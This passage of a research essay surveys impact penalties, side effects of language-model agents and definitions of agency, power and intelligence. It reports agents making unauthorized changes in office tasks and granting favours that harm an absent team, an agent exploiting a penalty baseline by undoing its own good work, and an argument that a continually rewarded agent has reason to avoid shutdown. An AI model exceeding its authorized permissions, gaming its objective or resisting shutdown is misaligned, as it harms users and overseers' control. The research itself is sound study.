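An agent trained with a simpler penalty, on every cell that differed from its starting state, caused fewer side effects than an AUP agent in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the last task, where the world keeps changing by itself, it usually earned no reward.

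The results also depended on the auxiliary reward. When the researchers replaced the learned number with a random combination of pixels, side effects fell by 48% in the last task but hardly changed when the task was to remove red cells. They were surprised that four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one, because adding more had helped in the gridworlds. At high weights the agent stopped moving. The researchers tested the agents in their training environments, so the results don't show how well the behaviour carries over to new ones.

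### Splitting a state and rescaling a reward

Suppose a robot's model has four states, all of which it could still reach if it did nothing. Breaking a vase makes one of them, the state with the vase whole, permanently unreachable. With δ = 1, relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/4 = 0.25. Now suppose the model also records which of five ways the whole vase is facing, and the robot can turn it. The model then has eight states, breaking the vase makes five of them unreachable, and the penalty rises to 5/8 = 0.625.

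This can change what the robot does. If a shortcut through the vase is worth 0.4 and the penalty's weight is 1, the robot breaks the vase under the first description and walks around it under the second. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight. If the five versions share the original weight of 1/4, the penalty stays at 0.25. But someone still has to decide which states are copies, as with POWER.

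AUP also depends on the scale of the auxiliary rewards. Unless the penalty is divided by SCALE, multiplying one of these rewards by ten multiplies its part of the penalty by ten. The SafeLife experiments used a formula without SCALE. Dividing by SCALE removes the problem only when all the auxiliary rewards are multiplied by the same number. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, each with a value of 10 if the agent does nothing. Action A lowers the values by 2 and 1, and action B lowers them by 1 and 2.5. A has the smaller penalty, but multiplying the first reward by ten gives B the smaller penalty, with or without SCALE.

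| Auxiliary rewards | Scaled penalty for A | Scaled penalty for B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3/20 = 0.15 | 3.5/20 = 0.175 |
| Both multiplied by ten | 30/200 = 0.15 | 35/200 = 0.175 |
| Only the first multiplied by ten | 21/110 ≈ 0.19 | 12.5/110 ≈ 0.11 |

B has more impact than A in the first two rows and less in the third, although each auxiliary reward represents the same preferences in every row. Standardizing each reward separately, as STARC does before comparing rewards, would remove this effect.

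Adding a constant to the auxiliary reward can also change the scaled penalty. With γ = 0.9, an extra reward of 1 at every step raises each value by 10 in a task that never ends. The differences stay the same but SCALE doubles, so the scaled penalty for A falls to 0.075. *Conservative Agency* proves that AUP's reward is invariant when the same positive affine transformation is applied to all the auxiliary rewards, provided that SCALE is itself a penalty, such as the penalty for some mild action. The designer then has to choose the mild action. The paper's experiments used the other version of SCALE.

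The penalty also depends on how the end of a task is modelled. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal usually ended the episode, so every auxiliary value fell to zero and the scaled penalty was exactly 1. An agent with λ above 1 therefore never finished its task. If the model had let the agent keep acting after it reached the goal, most of this penalty could have disappeared.

Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most k steps, their optimal values differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1. When γ = 0.996 and k = 3, this bound is about 3 out of a possible 250. As with POWER, moves that the agent can quickly undo therefore change optimal value only slightly. The theorem doesn't guarantee a large penalty for irreversible moves, since an auxiliary reward may not depend on what the agent destroys.

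There seems to be no uniqueness theorem for impact measures, and there are many rival definitions. *Low impact agency* (2023) reviews several, including distances between lists of features and differences in the probabilities of future events. One of these definitions measures impact relative to the previous step. Over a whole run, its terms cancel, as in potential shaping, leaving only the final state's distance from the baseline, so an agent is not penalized for damage that it later repairs. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead proposes rewarding an agent for staying able to do other tasks later, but leaves open how to choose the distribution of those tasks.

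### What counts as doing nothing

Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so a stepwise penalty wouldn't discourage it from spilling coffee in the car. A small model, in which the car is clean, stained or wrecked, shows how much the choice of default matters. From a clean car the agent can reach all three states, from a stained car only stained and wrecked, and from a wrecked car only wrecked. We take δ = 1 and compare the states one step later.

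| Action | Default is letting go, losses only | Default is letting go, any change | Default is staying in lane, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive carefully | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Spill the coffee | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Crash | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The car and the road are the same in every column, but the ranking changes with what "doing nothing" means. If it means letting go of the wheel, a penalty on losses ranks the three actions equally, and a penalty on any change ranks careful driving worst. If it means letting a lane-keeping system steer, the ranking is sensible.

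A designer can choose a better default for a car because people know what safe driving looks like. A default that works for every task is harder to find. One option is for the agent to hand each decision to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy that uses this default to judge performance. With this default, the measured impact would depend on which person takes over.

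### Side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling tools that send emails or edit files, often in settings such as an office, where nobody can list all the possible states. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have studied these agents' side effects mostly at evaluation time.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the baseline with a set of permissions. It gives 11 models 201 office tasks, each with a list of the changes the user has authorized, and counts any other change as collateral damage. For example, a user who asks for a reply to a customer hasn't authorized a comment on the linked internal ticket. The models caused collateral damage in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. When the request was ambiguous and the model should have asked a question first, the rate was 38.8%.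 GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 completed nearly the same share of tasks, but GPT-5.4 caused collateral damage in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

A run with several unauthorized changes still counts once, so describing one change as five can't alter these rates. The main choice left open is the list of permissions. The paper treats its list as a default that people can audit, not as the correct boundary for everyone. It also doesn't measure how much harm a change does.

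Other researchers grade tool calls by whether someone can undo them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, actions with an exact inverse, actions that can only be compensated for, and actions that can be neither reversed nor compensated for. *POLAR* (2026) computes a reversibility score between 0 and 1, using a weight for each annotated action and another for what is lost when an action can only be compensated for. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) applies fixed rules, but people still need judgment to write and review the records those rules rely on. Choosing these weights and classes, like choosing the state weights in relative reachability, requires deciding how much each kind of loss should count.

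*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) builds directly on AUP. It replaces the auxiliary rewards with scores from any set of overseers and adjusts the weight as failures occur, but the designer still chooses the default action.

### Is it enough that a penalty works?

One could reply that a penalty only has to prevent damage, and that several formulas might do this well. Some evidence supports this. A single auxiliary reward not designed for the task reduced side effects throughout the SafeLife tests. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents granted favours that could harm an absent team. An explicit penalty reduced the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1% in cases designed as traps, although the agents also granted fewer favours overall.

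The problem with this reply is that the agent optimizes the whole formula, including the penalty, so it can exploit a mistake in the baseline, as it did when it put the vase back on the belt. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that the stepwise baseline doesn't solve this, because people sometimes want the agent to offset its effects. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With simulated futures, the stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. The inaction baseline would give the agent a reason to close the door, but also a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

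One proposed solution is to keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent for every moment that its task stays complete. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to avoid shutdown.

Adjusting the weight doesn't always help either. In another of their examples, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. If one process makes a little toxic waste and another makes a greater mass of harmless oxygen, the penalty favours the toxic process until the weight is so high that the plant shuts down. Lindner and colleagues offer examples rather than experiments, and they still consider impact penalties promising.

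The practical defence is reasonable when people can test an agent where they will use it and correct the penalty when it fails, but weaker when they rely on tests from elsewhere. Turner and colleagues tuned AUP on the easy version of the grey-cell task, where it removed 72% of the side effects. With the same settings, it removed only about a quarter when the task was to remove red cells.

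## Agency: whether it depends on the observer's reference frame

Impact measures presuppose a choice of which part of the world is the agent, and measures of power and goal-directedness usually do too. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can attribute agency to a system only relative to a reference frame, a set of prior commitments whose choice is arbitrary.

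They build on a 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues. Under this definition, a system has agency if a boundary separates it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. A reference frame contains one commitment for each of these four properties.

### Four properties, tested on a thermostat

The boundary between an agent and its environment is often unclear. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Likewise, if a learning algorithm uses a neural network to process its observations, we can treat either the whole network or only its last few layers as the agent. Abel and colleagues cite Nan Jiang's result that important quantities, including the optimal policy, depend on this choice.

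It can also be unclear whether a system is the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball doesn't knock itself down. For harder cases, Abel and colleagues rely on a method for finding agents in a causal model, and its result depends on which variables the model includes.

Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. To pick out the meaningful goals, we need an extra principle, such as Dennett's test of whether attributing the goal to a system helps us predict its behaviour.

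Adaptivity means that a system's inputs influence its outputs. Suppose a policy follows a fixed rule that always gives the same action in the same situation. The policy is adaptive if any change of action counts, since it acts differently in different situations, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

A working thermostat can pass or fail on each property:

| Property | A frame in which the thermostat has it | A frame in which it doesn't |
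|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The system is the sensor and the switch | The system is the whole house, and the thermostat is one of its parts |
| Source of action | The causal model includes the people who designed it | The causal model includes only the finished device |
| Goal | A goal is meaningful if it predicts behaviour well | A goal is meaningful only if it predicts better than a simple mechanical rule |
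| Adaptivity | Any change in output counts | Only a change in the rule counts |

The argument about boundaries is the least persuasive. The switch and the house are different systems, so there is no conflict if one is an agent and the other isn't. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone. The argument about adaptivity has a similar weakness, because whether a system's output changes and whether its rule changes are different questions, each with a definite answer. The argument about goals is the strongest, since it is consistent with the theorem that any reward function is compatible with any policy.

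### No known definition, or no possible one?

Abel and colleagues take existing accounts of each property of agency and describe frames that lead to different verdicts. This supports the claim that no known definition of agency gives the same verdict in every reasonable frame. It does not establish the much stronger claim that no such definition is possible.

Proving the stronger claim would require defining a frame, stating the conditions a definition of agency must meet, and showing that no definition meeting them gives the same result in every frame. Without such conditions the claim is false, because a definition under which nothing is an agent gives the same result in every frame. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they offer neither a mathematical definition of frames nor a formal proof. They predict that frame dependence will remain however researchers define agency.

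A system's agency could also be the same in every frame even if some of the four properties vary. For example, a system might have a goal but not be adaptive in one frame, and be adaptive but have no goal in another. It wouldn't be an agent in either. To show that agency varies, we need one frame in which the system has all four properties and another in which it lacks at least one. The table provides such a pair of frames for the thermostat, but this doesn't show that every system has one.

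A judgment about agency can require a reference frame without changing from one frame to another. We need a unit to state a person's height, but whether she is taller than her brother doesn't depend on the unit. Similarly, an adult human might count as an agent in every frame that anyone would seriously use, even if thermostats don't.

### Agents in a causal model

The causal method comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

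In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three icy squares and chooses to go left or right. It ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore reaches the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse can learn this, the mouse should start going left.

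To represent such experiments, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a second variable, its mechanism, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mouse's mechanism is its decision rule. Their algorithm changes one mechanism at a time and records which others respond. It then uses two tests:

1. A variable is a decision if its mechanism responds to such a change, but stops responding once the variable no longer affects anything else.
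2. A variable is a utility if a decision rule still responds to changes in its mechanism after the experimenter has cut off all the variable's own effects. The mouse cares about its position only as a way to get cheese, so position fails this test and getting the cheese passes.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the algorithm recovers the correct decisions and utilities and assigns them to the correct agents. This is a uniqueness result for a fixed list of variables. But one assumption, that every agent maximizes expected utility after every change, makes the theorem more useful for ideal agents than for borderline systems. Another is that no two agents share a utility. If a robot and a human do, the algorithm merges them into one agent.

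The answer also depends on the list of variables. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. Three people might model this differently:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
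| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

In the first model, the thermometer is neither a decision nor a utility. In the second it is a decision, and in the third it is a utility. All three descriptions are reasonable and contain an agent, so this example shows that an agent's parts depend on the frame, but not that its existence does.

In other cases, the choice of reference frame does affect whether there is an agent. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat won't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But they do count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. By the same reasoning, they count an AI system's training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy once it stops changing. MacDermott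 and colleagues found a more troubling case, in which the algorithm finds an agent in a model with mechanism variables but none in essentially the same causal model without them.

### Intelligence and the reference machine

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends on a different choice, the universal machine that determines how simple each environment is. It assumes that the agent and its environment are already separate. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write an agent's score as

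Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν).

The sum is over all computable environments ν, and V(π, ν) is the value, from 0 to 1, that policy π achieves in ν. The weight w(ν) can be 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. AIXI is a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score.

By the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes K by at most a constant c. A change of up to c bits in complexity can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2ᶜ, so the score may not be nearly invariant. The constant becomes negligible relative to a quantity that grows without bound, but the score always lies between 0 and 1.

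Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever ("heaven") and another to a reward of 0 forever ("hell"). Suppose a new weighting gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and divides the remaining 0.1% among all environments in their old proportions. This is equivalent to adding about ten bits to the description length of each old environment, a small change given that Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits. Every agent that starts with the right action now scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001. For any two agents whose first actions differ, we can therefore choose a weighting that puts either one far ahead.

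Prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of machine. When a predictor based on program length guesses a computable sequence bit by bit, its number of mistakes is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine adds only a constant number of mistakes. The predictor sees each bit whether or not it guessed correctly, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior leads it to expect that any departure from some policy leads to hell, it will keep to that policy as long as it expects a tolerable reward, and it will never find out that the prior was wrong. AIXI with such a prior can score close to the minimum on the original machine. A policy of doing nothing can score almost as high as any agent can if the machine is chosen to suit it.

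Leike and Hutter therefore prove that this score depends on the choice of universal machine, whereas Abel and colleagues only argue that agency depends on the reference frame. No invariance theorem can hold for the score across all universal machines. A theorem for a smaller class of "natural" machines remains possible, but nobody has found a satisfactory class. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that this method gives no stable weights. If the class includes only machines with short translations to and from a trusted machine, someone still has to choose the trusted machine.

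### What a general agent's policy reveals

There is a positive result for agents that can achieve many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that such an agent's policy determines an approximate model of its environment. They make the following assumptions:

- The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
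- The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions without randomness.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the length of the longest sequence.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. Here δ is its failure rate.

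Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and P̂ the estimate that a researcher can work out from the policy. For n greater than 1, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that switching on a heater warms a cold room within a minute with probability 0.7. We ask the agent to do this ten times, letting the room cool in between. Before starting, the agent bets on the result by pressing one of two buttons. The left button wins if the room warms up at most k times, and the right button wins if it warms up more than k times. The chance that the room warms up at most six times is 35%, and the chance that it warms up at most seven times is 62%. An optimal agent therefore presses the right button when k = 6 and the left button when k = 7. A researcher who sees this switch can infer, without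 looking inside the agent, that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and can narrow that range by using more trials.

For an agent with δ = 0.1 and a transition with a probability of 0.5, the bound is about 0.11 for goals of depth 51 and about 0.011 for goals of depth 5,001. The bound is less useful for rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is 0.021, about twice the probability, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent knows the event can happen.

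The result depends on long-term goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for single-step goals, its policy gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities. An ordinary thermostat falls outside the theorem because it can't accept different goals. The requirement on the failure rate is less strict in practice. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, but a version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

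*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to random policies and partially observed environments. For random policies in fully observed environments, the proof requires δ to be less than 1/2. This bound is needed because, in the heater bets, an agent that chooses a button by tossing a fair coin has at least half the best possible chance of winning each bet, but its choices reveal nothing about the heater.

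The theorem makes the transition probabilities approximately unique for a given list of states and actions. If two agents meet the conditions, the models we extract from them must be close to each other, however differently the agents work inside. This is similar to the guarantee that Alice can find her natural latent in Bob's model. The "good regulator" theorem of 1970 is often cited for a similar conclusion, but Richens and colleagues point out that its "model" could be a rule that takes the same action in every state.

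The researcher supplies the agent's boundary and goals, so the theorem doesn't determine either. It also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. If two features of the environment change in the same step, the model's transition probabilities usually don't determine which one affects the other, although Kenton and colleagues' method requires this information.

What an agent must know also depends on which states are listed. An agent that can reliably make a room "warm" or "cold" must know the probabilities of moving between those two states, but it may know nothing about individual degrees. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many kinds of model at different levels of abstraction. The theorem applies at whichever level is used to define the states and goals.

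### Can a relative quantity be objective?

A quantity can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. Suppose a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h in a train that moves at 100 km/h. Her velocity is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Nobody considers velocity subjective for this reason, because anyone who knows one of these numbers and the speed of the train can calculate the other. The rule also leaves something invariant. She moves 5 km/h faster than a seated passenger in both frames. (At speeds close to that of light the rule is more complicated, but there still is one.)

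For agency to be objective in the same way, we would need a rule that converts the verdict in one frame into the verdict in another, given how the two frames are related. Converting through a third frame would also have to give the same answer.

The causal method has part of such a rule. Kenton and colleagues explain that if a model leaves out a utility, the variables that directly cause that utility become utilities, and if it leaves out a decision, the variables that decision directly affects become decisions. This accounts for all three thermometer models. Someone who has the full model can use the rule to predict what the smaller ones will show, but someone who has only the thermometer and its correctness can't tell that there was a blueprint. Kenton and colleagues leave a general theory of removing variables from these models to future work, and warn that a coarser choice of variables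 may affect whether the algorithm finds an agent.

For adaptivity, too, the stricter standard implies the looser one but not the reverse. A system that changes its rule will respond differently to the same input, so it also meets the looser standard, which requires just a change in output. But if we know only that a thermostat's output changes, we can't tell whether its rule would.

An agent's Legg-Hutter score on one machine can't be converted into its score on another, even if the relation between the machines is known, because two agents with equal scores on the first can score 0.999 and 0.001 on the second. The values an agent achieves in each environment don't depend on the machine, so one could try to judge agents by those values alone. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This standard is invariant, but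 Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets it, because for any policy and any rival that acts differently, some environment rewards the policy's actions and punishes the rival's.

There seems to be no direct published reply to Abel and colleagues, but some recent work takes a position on the same question. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to a chosen way of observing the system, a set of time horizons and a policy that maintains it. It argues that these choices specify the level of description under study, and so are not an arbitrary observer effect. But it compares systems only when all the choices match, so it offers no rule for moving between frames. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) locates agency in the mechanism by which a system starts its own actions rather than in an observer's interpretation. This could answer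 the argument about the source of action, but it sets aside how a system gets its boundary.

In biology, *DiFrisco and Gawne response* defends agency as a real property of living organisms, comparing it to phase transitions, which are real even though they arise from interactions between molecules. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that agency is unreal because lower-level mechanisms produce it. It does not address Abel and colleagues' claim, because an organism could have real agency whose extent still depended on where we drew its boundary.

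If no conversion rule exists, a principle for choosing the best frame could still make the choice less arbitrary. Abel and colleagues, following Dennett, suggest predictive or explanatory power as one candidate. But a frame's predictive power depends on who is predicting. A homeowner predicts a thermostat's behavior most easily from its goal, while an engineer can do as well from its wiring diagram. Someone able to track every molecule would need neither.

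## What the missing theorems say about the maturity of these concepts

Nobody seems to have proved a uniqueness theorem for impact measures or empowerment, and Abel and colleagues don't define a reference frame for agency mathematically. Even the theorem about natural latents takes the grouping of observations as given. These concepts may not be well understood yet, because their definitions rest on free choices and no theorem singles out one definition as right. If so, claims about AI systems that rely on them deserve less trust than their exact formulas suggest.

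### Why a missing theorem might matter

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people care about once someone optimizes for it. His example is the story of a Soviet factory that had to produce as many nails as possible and made tiny, useless ones. When the planners rewarded total weight instead, it made heavy lumps of steel. An AI system that optimizes a formal substitute for a human concept could exploit the difference between the two in the same way. Wentworth thinks some formalizations keep matching the concept even when a system optimizes for them, and he calls these "True Names".

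He illustrates this with a device that leaks a radio signal. Suppose the secret inside the device is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal is the square of the secret. The correlation between the two is zero, so an engineer who checks only the correlation will think the device is safe. But an eavesdropper can tell whether the secret is 0, which reveals 0.92 of the secret's 1.58 bits. If the engineer instead makes the mutual information zero, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the secret from the signal.

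Wentworth's argument is about robustness, and he doesn't mention uniqueness theorems, but we can connect the two. Suppose two formulas for impact agree in ordinary cases and disagree in strange ones. If those strange cases have a right answer, at least one formula gets it wrong, and a system that optimizes that formula hard may well end up in the cases where it fails. Disagreement between plausible definitions therefore shows where to expect failures.

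However, the radio example shows that a robust definition doesn't have to be unique. Many measures of dependence, including some based on Rényi's entropy, are zero exactly when two signals are independent, and any of them would have protected the device. A unique definition can also be poor. Pattanaik and Xu derived the ranking of menus by number of options from strong conditions, and called it naive.

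Wentworth proposes a different test, in which researchers prove, and check by experiment, that systems meeting the formal definition have the other properties people expect of the concept. STARC passes the mathematical half of this test, because a small STARC distance between two reward functions guarantees a small loss. POWER does less well, because optimal agents don't always prefer the state with more POWER.

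Computability is a better model for the inference. In the 1930s mathematicians wanted to define which functions a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure. Three of the definitions, based on Alonzo Church's λ-calculus, Gödel's general recursive functions and Alan Turing's machines, look nothing alike. Church had originally designed the λ-calculus for a different purpose. According to *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory*, he wanted a foundation for mathematics that avoided paradoxes. By 1937 Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing had proved that all three definitions pick out the same functions.

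*Formalism Freeness* (Kennedy, 2013) quotes a 1946 lecture in which Gödel explained why this mattered. He said the definition of computability was absolute, "not depending on the formalism chosen", whereas provability was defined only relative to a given formal language. He thought it clear that no single language gave the notion of provability people were looking for. The agreement between definitions of computability helped persuade him, but he thought Turing's analysis of the steps a person takes when calculating was what grounded the concept.

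Alignment research has little comparable to this. The smallest mediator and the largest redund are the same when a natural latent exists, but both concepts come from one theory. Researchers who started from different ideas about power have produced measures that disagree.

### Why it might not

Power, impact and optimization power are quantities, so running time is a fairer comparison for them than computability, which is a yes-or-no question. Running time depends on the machine as well as the problem. To check whether a word reads the same backwards, a Turing machine with one tape needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the word's length, while with two tapes the number grows only in proportion to the length. Computer scientists still treat running time as a mature concept. They often ask a coarser question that has the same answer for both machines, such as whether the number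 of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length.

Shannon's entropy also has alternatives, and the theorems about them show which of his conditions each one violates. When a choice is made in two stages, his third condition weights the entropy of the second stage by the probability of reaching it. In his example with the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, that weight is 1/2. *Generalization of Shannon-Khinchin Axioms to Nonextensive Systems and the Uniqueness Theorem* replaces each such weight p with p^q and proves a uniqueness theorem for the resulting entropies. The simplest is Tsallis's, (1 − Σ pᵢ^q)/(q − 1).

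With q = 2, the weight of the second stage falls to 1/4. The two stages have Tsallis entropies of 1/2 and 4/9, so the total is 1/2 + 1/4 × 4/9 ≈ 0.61, which matches the formula. However, the entropies of independent sources no longer add. One fair coin has a Tsallis entropy of 0.5, but two together have 0.75.

Rényi's entropy is still additive for independent sources. As *Generalized Shannon-Khinchin Axioms and Uniqueness Theorem for Pseudo-additive Entropies* explains, Rényi changed the kind of average in the definition. With q = 2, the three outcomes have an entropy of 1.36 bits, but adding the two stages in Shannon's way gives 1.42.

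Shannon's entropy is well understood despite these alternatives. People can use Shannon's formula to find how short a code can be, and Rényi's or Tsallis's with q = 2 to find how often two independent draws will match. Rival definitions do little harm when people know how they differ. Not knowing what one commits to by choosing one definition over another is a better sign of immaturity than lacking a unique definition. By this standard, voting power is a mature concept because two theorems explain how its main indices differ, but goal-directedness is still immature.

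### How hard have people looked?

A missing theorem is informative only if someone would probably have found it if it were true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a concept has a unique best definition. If past work had an 80% chance of finding the theorem when such a definition exists, the theorem's absence lowers the chance that one exists to about 17%. If past work had only a 10% chance of finding it, the absence lowers that chance only to about 47%.

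The conjecture about stochastic natural latents has had unusually close attention. It had a bounty and a failed proof before Lorell published an entirely new proof. A reader had also spent about three weeks trying to get a language model to prove it before giving up. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, who found the flaw in the first proof, had started the project to practice proofs of this kind.

The search for a measure of optimization was much shorter. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, from May 2023, ended with "The search continues". Three months later, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel published their theorem about expected utility and wrote that they didn't plan to continue working on the subject for now.

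Such theorems can also take years to appear. Constantino Tsallis proposed his entropy in 1988, and according to *Introduction to Nonextensive Statistical Mechanics and Thermodynamics*, Santos generalized Shannon's theorem to it in 1997 and Abe generalized Khinchin's version in 2000. POWER dates from 2019 and MEG from 2024. For most alignment concepts, the 10% figure is probably more accurate than the 80% figure.

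Language models may change this, because anyone can now attempt to prove a precisely stated conjecture with little effort. But someone has to state the conjecture first, and nobody seems to have done so for impact or agency. Which results people prove also depends on which problems have already been stated clearly. One contributor to the 2026 proofs about natural latents said the problem wasn't particularly important to the wider research programme but had been a fun challenge.

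### Concepts that may be families

"Power" may be like "size", which covers height, weight and volume, and nobody expects a theorem to choose between those. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study goal revelation, a quantity that lies between individual power and empowerment and measures how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that high individual power guarantees some revelation, and that revelation can never exceed empowerment.

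The guarantees don't work in the other direction. Suppose four buttons each produce a different one of the four things a person might want. Someone then rewires the buttons so that each produces a different outcome than before, still with no outcome repeated, and the person keeps pressing them as before. An observer who knows the new wiring can still work out the goal from the result, so revelation stays at 2 bits. Empowerment also stays at 2 bits, but the person never gets what they want.

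In simulations of random environments, the three measures agreed on the best state only about half of the time. They measure different things, so their disagreement doesn't suggest that two of them are mistakes. We learn more about power from the inequalities between them than we would from a uniqueness theorem for any one of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the three by itself is a safe objective for an AI system.

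### Four reasons why a theorem can be missing

A theorem may be missing because nobody has tried to prove it, because people have tried and failed, because it is impossible under stated conditions, or because the concept's purpose doesn't require it. Only failed attempts count against a concept, and only in proportion to the effort behind them. An impossibility proof is progress, because it shows which conditions conflict.

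| Concept | Missing result | Diagnosis | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction | A largest redund for every pair of observables, allowing for small errors | Attempted without success so far | Published record |
| Optimization power | Conditions that select something more informative than expected utility | Attempted without success | Published record |
| Goal-directedness | Conditions that select what to compare a goal with | Not attempted | Judgement |
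| Agency | A definition of frames, and a theorem about which verdicts survive a change of frame | Not attempted | Judgement, based on what Abel and colleagues leave undone |
| Power | One ranking that takes every goal into account | Impossible under stated conditions | A theorem about voting, applied to power by judgement |
| Impact | A single correct penalty | Not needed for the purpose | Judgement |

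**Natural abstraction.** Besides the question about the largest redund, it is also open how to group observations into variables, and probabilities alone cannot always determine the grouping. Suppose the world has four equally likely states. We can describe them with two yes-or-no variables, one separating states 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, and the other separating 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. We could also keep the first variable and let the second separate 1 and 4 from 2 and 3. Swapping states 3 and 4 turns one description into the other without changing any probability, so no rule that uses only the probabilities can select one over the other. A theorem that selects the variables has to use something else, such as which parts of the world are close together.

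**Optimization power.** MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel required that actions with higher expected utility score higher. A reader imagined a person who wants money and can either take a menial job or get away with an armed robbery that brings in less. The job counts as more optimization, although the robbery is harder to pull off. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's conditions measure how desirable a result is, while Yudkowsky's formula measures how unlikely a result at least that good would be by default. The failure here may have occurred because conditions that mix these two ideas may have no interesting solution.

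Measuring optimization power also requires knowing which part of the world is the agent, which is another unsolved problem. For example, to measure the optimization power of a friend driving you to the airport, you have to imagine the journey without the friend's intentions but with everything else unchanged. A good theory of the reference distribution may therefore have to wait for a theory of agency.

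MacDermott and colleagues don't look for conditions that only one measure of goal-directedness meets. Any future uniqueness theorem will need an assumption about how people or machines make mistakes, because without one, any behaviour is compatible with every reward function.

Abel and colleagues predict that agency will always depend on a frame. Proving or disproving this would be informative, but nobody can do either until someone defines what a frame is.

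**Power.** The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule meeting a few mild conditions can combine voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one group ranking. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended the result to voters who report utilities on scales that nobody can compare. If goals take the place of voters and situations the place of candidates, the theorem applies to any ranking of three or more situations by how well a finite list of goals can do in them. Suppose that the ranking:

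1. exists whatever values the goals give to the situations;
2. puts one situation above another if every goal does better there;
3. compares two situations without regard to any third;
4. stays the same if we rescale one goal's rewards or add a constant to them.

Then the ranking must follow one particular goal whenever that goal favours one situation over another, regardless of what the other goals favour. This defeats the purpose of measuring power across many goals.

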